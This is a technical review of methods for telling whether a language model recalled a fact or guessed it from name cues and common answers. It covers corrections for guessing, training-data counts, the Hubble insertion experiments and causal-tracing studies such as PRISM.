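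If a model can get over three-quarters of nationalities right from names alone, a right answer about an obscure person's citizenship is very weak evidence that it learned anything about that person. That score may overstate how often the model can guess correctly, though, because if the test used real people's names, the model may have recognised some of them. The rate of correct guesses would also depend on which nationalities a test includes, since a Spanish name fits about twenty countries and an Estonian name hardly more than one.

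*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) avoids the problem of recognition by using made-up people. The training data linked each surname to an attribute, and the researchers varied how reliable the link was. They then asked the models about people who were not in the data. When the link was strong, the models tended to give the attribute linked to the surname. No text about these people could have gone uncounted, and the models had no other facts about them to reason from, so the answers had to come from the names.

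A name cue can even override what the prompt says. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) reports that Mistral-7B-v0.2, when told that someone called Li Wei lived in Russia, still answered according to the name's cultural origin. Llama-3-70B, when told that George Washington lived in India, replied that he had lived in the United States. The second answer is presumably recall, but the two look alike because in both cases the model gave the answer it associated with the name. These are single examples from old models, so they don't show how often this happens.

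### Answers that fit the question

A model can also answer correctly about a rare subject without relying on the subject's name. Cao and colleagues studied how BERT reaches correct answers when given only the question, some solved examples, or a relevant paragraph.

When BERT was given only the question, its answers followed the relation prior, even on the balanced test. On the original LAMA, where a few answers are much more common than the rest, following the prior helps BERT answer correctly.

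Cao and colleagues also found that a more accurate wording can be one that happens to suggest the test's most common answers. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ, to measure how far BERT's answers without a subject were from the distribution of correct answers. Wordings written by people had an average divergence of 12.27 and an accuracy of 30.4%, while wordings found by automated search had a divergence of 10.27 and an accuracy of 40.4%.

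Some of the improved wordings don't even ask the right question. For the city where someone worked, "[name] used to work in ___" got 11.0% right, and "[name] was born in ___" got 40.3%. It's hard to see how asking about birth would help BERT recall where a person worked. More likely, it makes BERT name big cities, which are usually the right answers. (People do often work where they were born, so the wrong question may also bring out some real knowledge.)

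Putting ten solved examples, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", before each question raised BERT's accuracy from 30.4% to 36.2%. Cao and colleagues call this type guidance, because the examples mostly helped BERT identify the type of answer wanted. To check this, they ranked the right answer only among things of the same type, such as cities. The examples improved its rank for 33% of the questions, worsened it for 31% and left the rest unchanged, which is about what random changes would produce.

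BERT got none of the citizenship questions right with the original wording, "[name] is ___ citizen", probably because "French" fits the gap better than "France". With ten examples, accuracy rose by 43 points, and BERT had previously given the wrong type of answer to every question it now got right. The examples contained no information about the people in question and were chosen to exclude the answer, so whatever allowed BERT to pick the right country was either already in its parameters or in the name.

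This affects how we should read other results on rare entities. For example, Kandpal and colleagues gave each model four solved examples before every question. The examples are a reasonable way to elicit what a model learned, but they also help a model that learned nothing about the entity guess better.

In the third way, BERT gets a paragraph about the subject, so this isn't closed-book question answering. When the paragraph contained the answer, accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.1%, and when it didn't, accuracy fell slightly. Cao and colleagues call this answer leakage. The paragraph still helped after they blanked out the answer. Accuracy was 21 points higher than without any paragraph when BERT could fill in the blank from the rest of the text, and 7 points higher when it couldn't. BERT could evidently infer some answers from related information, at least when the paragraph supplied that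 information.

### Can a model learn a fact from a few documents?

Some evidence suggests that models can reliably learn facts they have seen only a few times, which would make guessing a less plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained models on made-up countries, and the models learned each capital well enough to answer direct questions from only about ten different statements. The models couldn't have guessed the answers, because a name like "Copperton" gives no hint of the country it belongs to.

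But those models were training on little else, and may have read each statement more than once. In ordinary pretraining, ten statements about Lemsalu would be scattered among billions of others. Gottesman and colleagues tracked a model during training and found that it learned few of the facts that had appeared only one to ten times since the previous test. Kandpal and colleagues found that deleting the relevant documents made little difference to their model's performance on rare questions.

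The experiment by Oji and colleagues allows a rough comparison with Lemsalu. Its Persian-related subjects, such as Iranian historical figures, have a median of 284 mentions in the English training text, close to Lemsalu's 307. When the wrong options came from the same culture as the right one, so that the name was no longer a clue, the model did barely better than chance on these facts in English. So a few hundred mentions seem to have taught this model almost nothing it could use to answer these questions.

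This result doesn't apply directly to Lemsalu. The model is far smaller than the largest one Jiang and colleagues trained, which has 13 billion parameters. More than a third of the Persian-related subjects had fewer than 100 English mentions, and a mention of the subject may not state the fact. Choosing between Iranian cities is also harder than naming a country. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a right answer after a few hundred mentions must be recall.

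*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* looks for the number of documents that best separates the facts OLMo gets right from those it gets wrong. In English, the best cut-off was 108 documents, which classified 82% of the facts correctly. But OLMo gets about 80% of the English questions right, so predicting that it is always right would do almost as well. The test also contains few rare facts in English, and 108 shouldn't be read as the number of documents needed to learn one.

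### Other facts and missed text

In the same study, OLMo correctly answered 209 of the 1,197 facts in Arabic and 238 in Korean even though their counts fell below the cut-off for that language. There were only seven such facts in English. These facts were not necessarily rare in absolute terms, because the Arabic cut-off was 3,485 documents.

The study's explanation is that OLMo learned most of these facts from English text and could use them in the other language. If so, the Arabic count left out the English documents OLMo learned them from. As evidence, the study reports that OLMo's internal representations of a question and its English version were more similar for the rare facts it got right than for those it got wrong.

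However, many of these successes were in relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion. We would expect the same if OLMo were guessing, since a guess among six continents is often right. The study also found that accuracy on these facts rose early in training, passing 60% in Arabic, Greek and Korean within the first 20,000 of 400,000 steps. This also fits both transfer from English and guessing, because a model should pick up typical answers early. Transfer is very plausible for some of these facts, but we can't tell how many without estimating how many OLMo would get right by guessing.

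Oji and colleagues' results are better evidence that a co-occurrence count can miss text that a model learns from, because they deleted text and retrained the model. They tested the model in Persian, against hard wrong answers, on facts it had got wrong in English. It got 32.1% right after training on the complete Persian text and 30.1% after training without the sentences that contain both the subject and the answer, a difference of about five facts. Accuracy fell to 24.4% only when every sentence that mentions the subject was removed.

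The rest of the text about the subjects therefore mattered more for these facts, either because it gave the answer in a neighbouring sentence or because the model could infer the answer from it. For example, a model could reasonably infer that a poet was born in Shiraz from text that mentions only that she taught at a school there and is buried there.

To separate inference from missed text, one could delete every passage that states the answer in any form and leave the other facts about the subject in place. The subjects in this experiment were fairly common in Persian, with a median of over 30,000 mentions. A model has fewer other facts to reason from when the subject is rare, so inference should be less common. Missed text should matter more, because finding a single extra document could double the count.

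### Citizenship, birthplace and date of birth

A correct answer about a rare person is much stronger evidence of recall for some questions than for others. Citizenship is easy to guess, because many names suggest a country and there are fewer than 200 countries to choose from.

City of birth is harder to guess than country, because a name may suggest the country but the model still has to pick a city. The largest city is often the best guess, so a correct answer of "Budapest" or "Paris" is weaker evidence of recall than a correct answer of a small town. BERT correctly answered about one in ten of the birthplace questions that remained after Poerner and colleagues' filtering, and even some of those answers may have come from the relation prior.

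An exact date of birth is close to impossible to guess. If a singer could have been born at any time in a 60-year period, there are about 22,000 possible dates. A name may hint at the decade, because first names go in and out of fashion, but that still leaves over 3,000. LAMA includes a simpler version, in which BERT had to fill in a single word, in effect the year. BERT got 1.6% right, roughly the score from always naming the same common year. The name filter removed none of these questions.

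The other explanations are also less likely for dates. A model could work out a birthday from a report that someone turned 40 on a certain day, but few other facts would reveal it. The relation prior helps little because no date is much more common than the rest. If a model gives the right date for an obscure person, it almost certainly learned the date from text. If a search finds no such text, the most likely explanation is that the search missed it.

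Failure on dates is much less informative. A model may have learned a singer's nationality from a dozen articles that call her Estonian, only one of which gives her date of birth. A model that gets the date wrong could still be recalling her nationality. A fair comparison would use birth dates and nationalities that appear in similar numbers of documents, even if they belong to different people. If the model did much better on the nationalities, guessing would probably explain most of the difference, though exact dates may also be harder to remember.

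## How can counts help estimate whether an answer was recalled?

Suppose a model gets 40% of obscure people's citizenships right and also 40% of their birth years. The birth years are much better evidence of recall because they are harder to guess. We can estimate how much better from how often guessing alone would give the right answer to each question.

### Correcting for guessing

Let $r$ be the share of facts that the model recalls, and suppose it guesses the rest with a guess rate of $g$. Its accuracy is then

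$$A=r+(1-r)\,g$$

and solving for $r$ gives

$$r=\frac{A-g}{1-g}$$

If recalled answers are always right, the recalled share of the right answers is $r/A$.

The correction comes from educational testing. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives it as $R-W/(C-1)$, where $R$ is the number of right answers, $W$ the number of wrong ones and $C$ the number of choices per question. Someone with 25 right and 12 wrong answers on a five-choice test scores 22. The formula assumes that the 12 wrong answers came from 15 blind guesses, 3 of which were right. If nobody skips a question, dividing the score by the number of questions gives the expression for $r$ above, with $g=1/C$.

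The figures in this example are invented:

| Question | Accuracy | Guess rate | Facts recalled | Recalled share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare people, citizenship | 40% | 35% | 7.7% | 19% |
| Rare people, birth year | 40% | 2% | 39% | 97% |
| Popular people, citizenship | 90% | 35% | 85% | 94% |

The counts are used only to sort people into groups, each with its own accuracy and guess rate to put into the formula. If the model recalls more facts about people who appear more often in its training text, $r$ should be near zero for people who don't appear at all and rise with each higher-count group. Each estimate describes a whole group, so it doesn't show which of the rare people's citizenships the model recalled.

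### Partial knowledge

The formula assumes that a test taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Lord (1974) calls this assumption "usually totally implausible" in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*. People often know enough to rule out some choices. In one of Frary's examples, someone who can rule out one of four choices on each of 15 questions should get 5 right by guessing among the rest, and the formula still gives them 1⅔ points. Frary therefore warns against reading the corrected score as the score the person would have got without guessing.

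The problem can be worse for language models. Suppose a model has learned the decade in which each person was born but none of the exact years. It would get about 10% of the years right by guessing within the decade. With a guess rate of 2%, the formula implies that the model recalled 8% of the birth years, or 82% of those it got right, although it recalled none. The formula comes closer to measuring whether the model learned something useful about a person than whether it recalled the fact.

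Wrong information can instead push accuracy below the guess rate, which makes $r$ negative. For example, a model that has come to associate a person with the wrong country will do worse than one that guesses from the name.

### Measuring the guess rate

The score from always giving a relation's most common answer is a crude estimate of how well a model would do by guessing. It ignores clues in names, so it is too low when those clues help. But it can be too high for a model whose most frequent guess isn't the most common answer in the test.

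One can instead ask the model to guess from the name alone. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, given a simple instruction, chose the right nationality from 99 options for 75.9% of names. A classifier trained only on letter patterns in about 60,000 names was right for 48.1%. The first figure overstates the guess rate if GPT-4.1-mini recognised some of the people, and the second probably understates it.

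The estimated share of recalled answers depends heavily on the guess rate. If a model answered 80% of citizenship questions correctly, it would have recalled 77% of its right answers at a guess rate of 48.1%, but only 21% at a guess rate of 75.9%.

The guess rate also depends on how the question is asked. When GPT-4.1-mini named a nationality, its answer was in the correct region, out of 14 world regions, 86.2% of the time. When asked for the region directly, it was right only 71.5% of the time, perhaps because it drew the regions' borders differently. The guess rate and the accuracy should therefore be measured with the same question and the same scoring.

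Putting invented names into the original question can help estimate how often the model would guess correctly from a name alone. An invented person has no correct answer, so each one is matched to a real person. If the real person is Estonian, one counts how often the model answers "Estonia" for an invented name that looks just as Estonian. The estimate will be too high if the invented names are more typical of their countries than real names are, which seems likely, and too low if the model declines to answer more often about people it doesn't recognise.

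Another method from testing theory probably doesn't carry over to language models. Keats (1953), in *An Investigation of the Problem of Correction for Guessing*, estimated the chance of guessing correctly by giving people the same test repeatedly. This presumably works because people who guess at random tend to change their answers. But a model that guesses from a name may give the same answer every time.

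### People outside the training text

Researchers can also estimate a guess rate using real people who don't appear in the training text. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, used this comparison to test whether models had memorised email addresses and phone numbers. They tested three models in 32 languages and measured the cue as the longest string of characters shared by the prompt and the answer, divided by the answer's length. For example, a prompt with the name Jane Doe gives away most of janedoe@gmail.com.

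Given details such as a person's name, the largest model produced the right email address for only 0.06% of prompts. About 80% of the correct addresses were Gmail addresses, and on average the part before the @ sign was almost entirely in the prompt. With weak cues, the success rate was close to zero. With strong cues, the models also produced some addresses that were not in their training text, and the largest model gave addresses similar probabilities whether or not they were in that text.

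If a model does about equally well on seen and unseen addresses with equally strong cues, $A$ is close to $g$ and there is little sign of recall. Leaving out the strong cues, as Luo and colleagues recommend, also removes most of the guessing, but it excludes easy answers that a model may have memorised, as filtering LAMA does. The largest model has 13 billion parameters and performs far below current ones, so the low success rates don't show how much newer models memorise.

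The accuracy of a model retrained without the supporting text most closely matches the definition of the guess rate. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, describes this comparison for personal details. The retrained model's accuracy will overestimate the guess rate if the deletion missed some of the supporting text or left other facts that reveal the answer, and underestimate it if training on less text made the model weaker in general.

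In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided most of these problems by adding text instead of deleting it. They wrote biographies of made-up people and chose at random whether each would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training text. They also removed existing documents that matched the added text, and trained otherwise identical models without the additions. The largest models have 8 billion parameters.

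A model's accuracy on the biographies that appear zero times gives the guess rate for all the others, because people were assigned to the groups at random. The facts also vary in how easy they are to guess. Wei and colleagues chose names to fit the nationalities, so a model can guess a nationality from the name, but it cannot guess the random identification number.

*Hubble* also shows why a count that predicts recall in one model may not predict it in another. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized text less strongly than those trained on 100 billion, and models could forget text that appeared only early in training. A hundred documents about a singer may therefore be enough for one model to learn her nationality but too few for another.

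### When easy guesses are also the facts a model learns

The formula assumes that the facts a model has learned are neither easier nor harder to guess than those it hasn't. This is doubtful, because a common answer may be both easier to learn and easier to guess. For example, a model may easily learn that someone is American because the training text often links people to the United States, and "American" is also a good guess.

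Even without this assumption, the two measured rates put limits on $r$. A model that recalls some facts and guesses the others beats pure guessing only on facts that it recalls and would have guessed wrong. These make up a share $A-g$ of all facts, so it must have recalled at least that many. It also can't have recalled more than it got right:

$$A-g\;\le\;r\;\le\;A$$

In the invented example, the model recalled between 38% and 40% of the rare people's birth years, so at least 95% of its right answers were recalled. It recalled between 5% and 40% of their citizenships, so between an eighth and all of its right answers could have been recalled, even if the guess rate of 35% is exactly right. The estimate of 19% therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption. For the popular people's citizenships, at least 61% of the right answers were recalled.

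The example also assumes the same guess rate for rare and popular people, which may be wrong. Popular people may come more often from countries the model tends to guess. If the guess rate for popular people were 60% instead of 35%, the recalled share of their right answers would fall from 94% to 83%. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, GPT-4.1-mini gave the right nationality for 79.4% of names from the third of nationalities with the most names in the data, and for 72.5% from the third with the fewest. This concerns common nationalities, not popular people, but it shows that the guess rate can differ between groups.

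Small errors in the guess rate matter much more for the rare people. A guess rate of 30% would raise the recalled share from 19% to 36%, and one of 40% would reduce it to zero.

### Varying the count and the cue separately

A good study would use one relation at a time, such as citizenship, and sort people by how many training documents mention them with their country and by whether their name suggests the right country, suggests a wrong one, or gives little indication. Every combination should contain the same mix of countries, because if the frequently mentioned group had more Americans, a model that answers "American" by default would seem to recall more about that group.

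If the tested model judges which nationality a name suggests, the people it recognises will rarely end up in the group with misleading names, because the model will give their real nationality. A letter-pattern classifier is less accurate but can't recognise anyone it wasn't trained on.

The researcher should also pair each real person with an invented one who has a similar name, and ask the model the same question about both. If the model only guesses, its accuracy should depend on the name and hardly at all on the count, whereas recall should make accuracy rise with the count even when the names are misleading.

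Such a study needs many people. With 500 real and 500 invented people in a group, the difference between 40% and 35% has a margin of error of about six points, so it could easily be due to chance. A study using birth years needs far fewer people because the difference is so large.

Even in a well-matched study of real people, a high count may only reflect a person's prominence in text that nobody counted. Inserting biographies into the training text a random number of times solves this problem. However, the names in the *Hubble* biographies always fit the nationality, so the name doesn't vary as a cue. One could train similar models in which a third of the people have names from a different country, and assign both the name and the number of copies at random.

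### Correct answers that go against the cue

A misleading name is useful because the model is unlikely to guess right. If it would guess the right answer for a particular name with probability $g_i$, then the probability that it recalled a right answer is

$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)\,g_i}$$

Suppose again that a model recalls the citizenship of 7.7% of rare people. If a person's name is so helpful that the model would guess right 90% of the time, there is only an 8.5% chance that the model recalled a right answer rather than guessing it. If the name is so misleading that the model would guess right 1% of the time, the chance is 89%. One right answer about a person with a misleading name is stronger evidence of recall than dozens of right answers about people with helpful names.

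GPT-4.1-mini guessed from Santokh Singh Matharu's name that he was Indian, but he is Kenyan. A model that answers "Kenya" when asked about his citizenship has very likely learned something about him. This is the strongest evidence available from a model's answers alone, but the model may still have inferred his citizenship from other facts or named Kenya only because it often appears with his name.

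Some names that mislead a model are better tests of recall than others. GPT-4.1-mini misidentified José Manuel Hernández, a Guatemalan, as Mexican. His name is common across Latin America, so a model could occasionally guess "Guatemala" without recalling the answer. The right answer also shouldn't be the model's default guess, as "United States" may be for an American with a Polish name.

A recall rate measured on people with misleading names can't simply be applied to everyone else, because these people may not be typical. A misleading name may lead a model to a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one, which would make recall look rarer than it is. On the other hand, articles may be more likely to state someone's nationality when their name suggests a different one.

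Saynova and colleagues use three criteria to identify individual answers that a model probably recalled. The subject must be popular, judged by Wikipedia page views. The correct answer must be among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the question, and it must not be one that the subject's name or the question's wording suggests.

They also looked at 1,209 facts that earlier research had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because the model completed them correctly. They judged that the model probably relied on cues for 510 of them, and that 365 were about subjects too obscure for it to have memorised the facts.

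For Llama 2 13B, 601 facts met the researchers' standard for recall. They describe this as a way to collect clear examples. It can't be used to estimate how much a model recalls overall, because it leaves out every recalled fact that the model could also have guessed from the name, which may well include Astrid Lindgren's birthplace.

### Using counts to reward true sentences

Fan and colleagues use counts to judge whether a sentence is likely to be true, which is a different question from whether the model recalled it. Their system, CorVer, trains a model by reinforcement learning, meaning that the model writes many answers and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. A small language model picks out each sentence's subject and object, and their Wikipedia count sets the reward:

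| Matches in Wikipedia | Reward for the sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |

A correct final answer normally earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so these rewards are small in comparison. The trained model answers without access to the counts.

CorVer raised accuracy for all six models on all five question sets, by an average of 4.6 to 11.3 points per model. It scored best in 17 of 20 comparisons with four other training methods. For two of the models, it took under two hours on average, while the other methods took ten to nineteen.

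The counts themselves seem to improve accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B got 18.5% of PopQA right before training, 20.1% after training without the count-based reward and 26.3% with it. Each trained version comes from a single run. Training penalised both versions as much for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer. This encourages guessing, but since both had the same incentive, it alone can't explain the larger gain with the counts.

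However, the models' higher accuracy could come from better recall of facts they had already learned or from better guessing, since the counts give them no new text to learn from. Averaged over the six models, accuracy on PopQA rose by 12.3 points for the most popular quarter of subjects and by 7.0 points for the least popular quarter, which fits either explanation. Measuring the guess rate with invented names before and after training would help to separate the two.

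The reward would often be misleading as a test of recall, because it penalizes a model for correctly recalling a rare fact and rewards it for guessing a common pairing, whether or not the guess is true. In one example, a model wrote that "the team" had beaten the Buffalo Sabres in game 5 of the 1975 Stanley Cup Finals on May 19. The sentence earned the full reward because "team" and "Buffalo Sabres" often appear together, but the deciding game was game 6, on May 27.

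CorVer normally ignores the relation between subject and object, but Fan and colleagues also tried a version that checks it. When a subject and object had at least 20 matches, this version searched again with the words for the relation added, and gave a small penalty if it found nothing. Llama-3.2-3B scored 61.3% on TriviaQA with this version and 66.2% with the normal one. This was one run on one model, and the check only looks for particular words, so a true sentence saying that someone "hails from" Florence could lose its reward because Wikipedia uses "was born in".

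## Do recalled and guessed answers differ inside the model?

Estimates based on counts and guess rates apply to groups of questions, so they rarely show whether a model recalled a particular answer. If a model used different computations to recall a fact and to guess it from a name, one could check a single answer by examining how the model produced it. Saynova and colleagues looked for such differences in GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2, which are open models far less capable than current ones.

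Researchers found that recalled answers have a different internal pattern from guessed ones. But the recalled answers were about well-known subjects and the guesses were about obscure or invented ones, so the difference may partly come from the model recognising the subject.

### Sorting predictions into groups

Saynova and colleagues call their method PRISM. One of its four groups is generic text, where the next word isn't a fact, such as "other" after "Benjamin later joined a number of". The other three come from seven relations, including birthplace, citizenship and field of work, each worded in at least five ways.

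| Group | Subjects | Wordings that produce the answer | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesswork | Real, up to 1,000 page views | One | Sonar Kollektiv originated in Russia |
| Heuristics | Invented | At least five | Serok Nuvrome is a citizen of Ukraine |
| Exact recall | Real, at least 1,000 page views | At least five | Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore |

A wording counts if the answer is among the model's three most likely next words. The page views are averages from 2019.

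Three filters check for cues. The first flags an answer that overlaps with the subject's name, as when GPT-2 XL answers that Olre Hellspirit comes from "Hell". The second adapts the name filter that Poerner and colleagues used on LAMA, but flags an answer if it is among the model's ten most likely completions instead of the top three. The third replaces the subject with "He", "She" or "It". It flagged GPT-2 XL's answer that the invented Balo Windhair was a citizen of Canada, because "Canada" is also a likely answer when the sentence starts with "He". A prediction goes in the heuristics group if exactly one filter flags it, and in the recall group if no filter flags it and the answer is correct.

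The researchers took the invented names from an online name generator. For people, they used 1,000 fantasy names and 200 names each in German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese styles, and checked that none matched a Wikidata entry. The model can't have learned facts about these people, so any confident answer about them must come from cues.

This also gives an estimate of how much the filters miss. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects that no filter flagged, compared with 8,352 that exactly one filter flagged, so the filters missed up to about one in six cue-based guesses. For instance, GPT-2 XL predicted that the invented "Nina Schopenhauer" was a philosopher, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. More than half of the missed cases were about invented capital cities, which the name filter can't check because it only handles people's names.

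Some of the recall examples also look guessable from the name. Ong is a common surname in Singapore. The music genre Shibuya-kei was created in Japan, and Shibuya is a district of Tokyo. A more convincing example is Llama 2 completing the origin of the band Don Broco with the start of "Bedford", which nothing in the name suggests.

### An audit of supposedly recalled facts

The 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL was thought to know come from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements to complete. Earlier studies of how models recall facts had often used them on the assumption that a correct answer was a recalled one. The filters flagged 510 of these facts. The wording alone suggested the answer in 335 cases, the name alone in 155, and both in 20. The name filter applied to only 205 of the 1,209 facts and flagged 175 of them.

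Removing the flagged facts and those with subjects below the page-view threshold left about 478 facts, or 40% of the original set. Some of these could still be unconfident guesses, because CounterFact has only one wording for each fact, which makes it impossible to check consistency across wordings.

As with the filtered LAMA, the model may have recalled some of the flagged facts anyway. The filters flagged 47% of the facts about obscure subjects and 41% of those about popular ones. We'd expect a larger difference if the model had mostly guessed the facts about obscure subjects and recalled those about popular ones. Saynova and colleagues suggest that many of the unflagged facts about obscure subjects contain cues that the filters missed. This is plausible, but GPT-2 XL may also have learned some of these facts, since page views only roughly indicate how much training text there is about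 a subject.

Some of the statements were bad tests. In one, the model has to complete "plays the sport of ice", where "hockey" is the obvious next word for any player. Eight contain the word "not", including one whose supposedly correct completion makes it state that the language of Louis Bonaparte is not that of the French.

### Causal tracing

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a state, a list of numbers representing that token in its context. Each layer updates the states in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP transforms each state separately.

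Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures how much a given state contributes to an answer. It takes three runs of the model. Suppose the model gives "Sweden" a probability of 60% after "Astrid Lindgren was born in". In the second run, the researcher adds random noise to the tokens of the name, and the probability falls to 10%. In the third run, the noise is still there, but the researcher replaces one state with its value from the first run. If the probability rises to 35%, that state has recovered half of what the noise removed:

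$$\frac{P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{noised}}}{|P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{noised}}|}=\frac{35-10}{60-10}=0.5$$

The researcher repeats this for every token and layer and averages the results over many questions.

The first two runs alone can help show whether an answer depends on the subject, because an answer that barely does should remain likely despite the noise. In the CounterFact audit, noise made the original answer more likely for 22 facts, 18 of which the wording filter had flagged. For another 37 facts, the answer lost less than 40% of its probability.

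Meng and colleagues found that middle-layer MLPs matter most at the last token of the subject's name. They took this to be where the model retrieves what it learned about the subject. In PRISM, only the recall group had a clear peak there. For the heuristics group, no single position was decisive, though the end of the name mattered somewhat more than it did for generic text. For guesswork and generic text, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. Both Llama 2 models gave similar results.

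Saynova and colleagues then combined 330 recall, 340 heuristics and 330 guesswork predictions. The average for this mixture had the same peak as recall, although two-thirds of the predictions came from the heuristics and guesswork groups, which had no such peak. A peak in an average over correct answers is therefore not evidence that the model recalled most of them. The researchers suggest that recalled answers may dominate the average because the model usually gives them higher probabilities. They say that such a mixture can produce the earlier studies' results, but don't claim that this is what happened.

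The 1,000 recall predictions from GPT-2 XL cover at most 191 facts, because most facts appear in several wordings. The main results use the predictions with the highest probabilities. The last token of the prompt mattered more in the predictions with the lowest probabilities, so the pattern depends on the model's confidence as well as the prediction's group.

### Can the pattern identify a single recalled answer?

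Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to sort individual predictions into the four groups using the traces. Its accuracy was 0.72 for GPT-2 XL, 0.78 for the smaller Llama 2 and 0.74 for the larger one, compared with 0.25 for random guessing.

For GPT-2 XL, the classifier correctly labelled 180 of 250 recall predictions and mislabelled 28 of 250 heuristics predictions as recall. Its recall labels would be less reliable where recall is uncommon. In the earlier invented example about rare people's citizenships, the model had recalled 19% of its right answers and guessed the rest. If the classifier made errors at the same rates there, only about 60% of its recall labels would be correct.

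The rates may also overstate how well the classifier works. Unless the researchers kept all wordings of a fact together when they split the data into training and test sets, the classifier was tested on facts it had already seen in other wordings.

### Attention knockout

Attention knockout tests whether the model's prediction at the last token of the prompt depends on information from the subject. The researcher blocks attention from the last token to the subject's tokens over a few neighbouring layers (nine at a time in GPT-2 XL) and measures how far the answer's probability falls. Mor Geva and colleagues used the method on CounterFact in 2023. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, and blocking attention to the other words lowered it by up to 45%.

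In PRISM, blocking the subject lowered the probability by up to 80% for recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. Blocking the other words had a larger effect on guesswork and generic text, lowering the probability by about 50% for both. This fits the idea that a recalled answer depends more on the subject, while an unconfident guess depends more on the wording.

The heuristics results are harder to explain, because blocking the subject made hardly any difference. It even raised the probability of answers based on the wording, which makes sense if the name was only a distraction. But it only slightly lowered the probability of answers based on names. If GPT-2 XL predicts that the invented Hirashima Hideyoshi is a citizen of Japan because his name looks Japanese, it has to get that information from the name somehow.

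Saynova and colleagues write that this needs further analysis. The information may take an indirect route. In "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of", the words after the name can attend to the name, and the last token can attend to those words. Knockout blocks only the direct connection, so a small effect doesn't prove that the answer was independent of the name.

### Recall or familiarity?

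The recall group's subjects have more page views than those of the other two groups, and its answers are all correct. Answers about invented people can't be correct, and the guesswork group could include both right and wrong predictions. PRISM therefore doesn't compare recalled answers with correct guesses, which is the comparison we need.

Page views are the bigger problem, because models seem to have an internal signal for whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's state into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Some components were active almost only at the end of names familiar to the model, and others almost only at the end of unfamiliar names. The same components made this distinction for basketball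 players, films, cities and songs. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

The components that best separate known from unknown names are in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. In causal tracing, recall also peaks there.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that strengthening the component for unknown names made the model pay less attention to the subject, even for known subjects. Strengthening the component for known names had the opposite effect. In one example, a chat model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but made up an answer after the researchers strengthened the component for known names. A model can therefore act as if it recognises someone when it has no facts about them to recall.

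If recognising a name makes a model attend to it more, the 80% drop for recalled answers may partly measure familiarity. A model that recognises a famous person but guesses their citizenship might produce the same pattern. However, Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Their components may therefore indicate that the model has facts available, not just that the name is familiar. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the right answers may have been guesses.

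### Comparing equally popular subjects

Cheang and colleagues' experiment allows a comparison in which popularity matters less. They asked LLaMA-3-8B for people's parents, spouses and dates of birth, leaving out easily guessed facts such as citizenship, so its right answers were probably mostly recalled. They tried to tell right answers from wrong ones using either internal signals or page views, separately for errors that depended strongly on the subject and for all other errors.

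| Information used | Right answers vs errors that depend on the subject | Right answers vs other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| State at the end of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| State at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Each score is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

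Page views separated right answers from errors that did not depend on the subject almost as well as the internal signals did, so much of what those signals detect may be familiarity. Page views could not separate right answers from errors that did depend on the subject, which means the people in both groups were similarly popular. Most of the internal difference between these two groups also disappeared, though a score of 0.69 suggests that some remained.

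Part of this similarity comes from how Cheang and colleagues selected the errors. They used the effect of blocking attention to the name, so attention to the name should look similar in both groups. But disrupting the states at the name and at the last token also had similar effects on both groups, and they didn't use those measures to select the errors.

These results make familiarity a serious alternative explanation for the PRISM pattern. They can't settle the matter, because they compare recalled answers with wrong answers rather than with correct guesses about equally familiar subjects.

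Such a control is hard to build from real people. If a person is famous, the model has probably learned their citizenship, so it is difficult to find a right answer that was certainly a guess. The models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on labelled Wikipedia text would help, because one could choose subjects with equal numbers of mentions and check which facts the text never states. But these models get few rare facts right, so the sample would be small.

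Adding text about invented people would be a cleaner test. The *Hubble* biographies already have names that fit the person's nationality. One could insert every biography the same number of times but leave the nationality out of a random half. The model would be equally familiar with the people in both halves, and it could get the missing nationalities right only by guessing or inferring them from other details. If causal tracing found the same peak for right answers in both halves, the peak would be a sign of familiarity. A clearly larger peak for the people whose biographies state the nationality would be good evidence that the peak reflects recall.

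### Linear representations and training frequency

Another internal measure is closely related to how often facts appear in the training text. The rule that *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* looks for, which leads from a relation's subjects to their objects, is a linear formula:

$$o \approx Ws+b$$

Here $s$ is the model's state for the subject at a middle layer, and $o$ is the final state from which it predicts the object. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are specific to the relation. If the model represents "plays the instrument" linearly, the same $W$ and $b$ map Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar. The study estimates $W$ and $b$ from eight examples by measuring how small changes in $s$ affect $o$.

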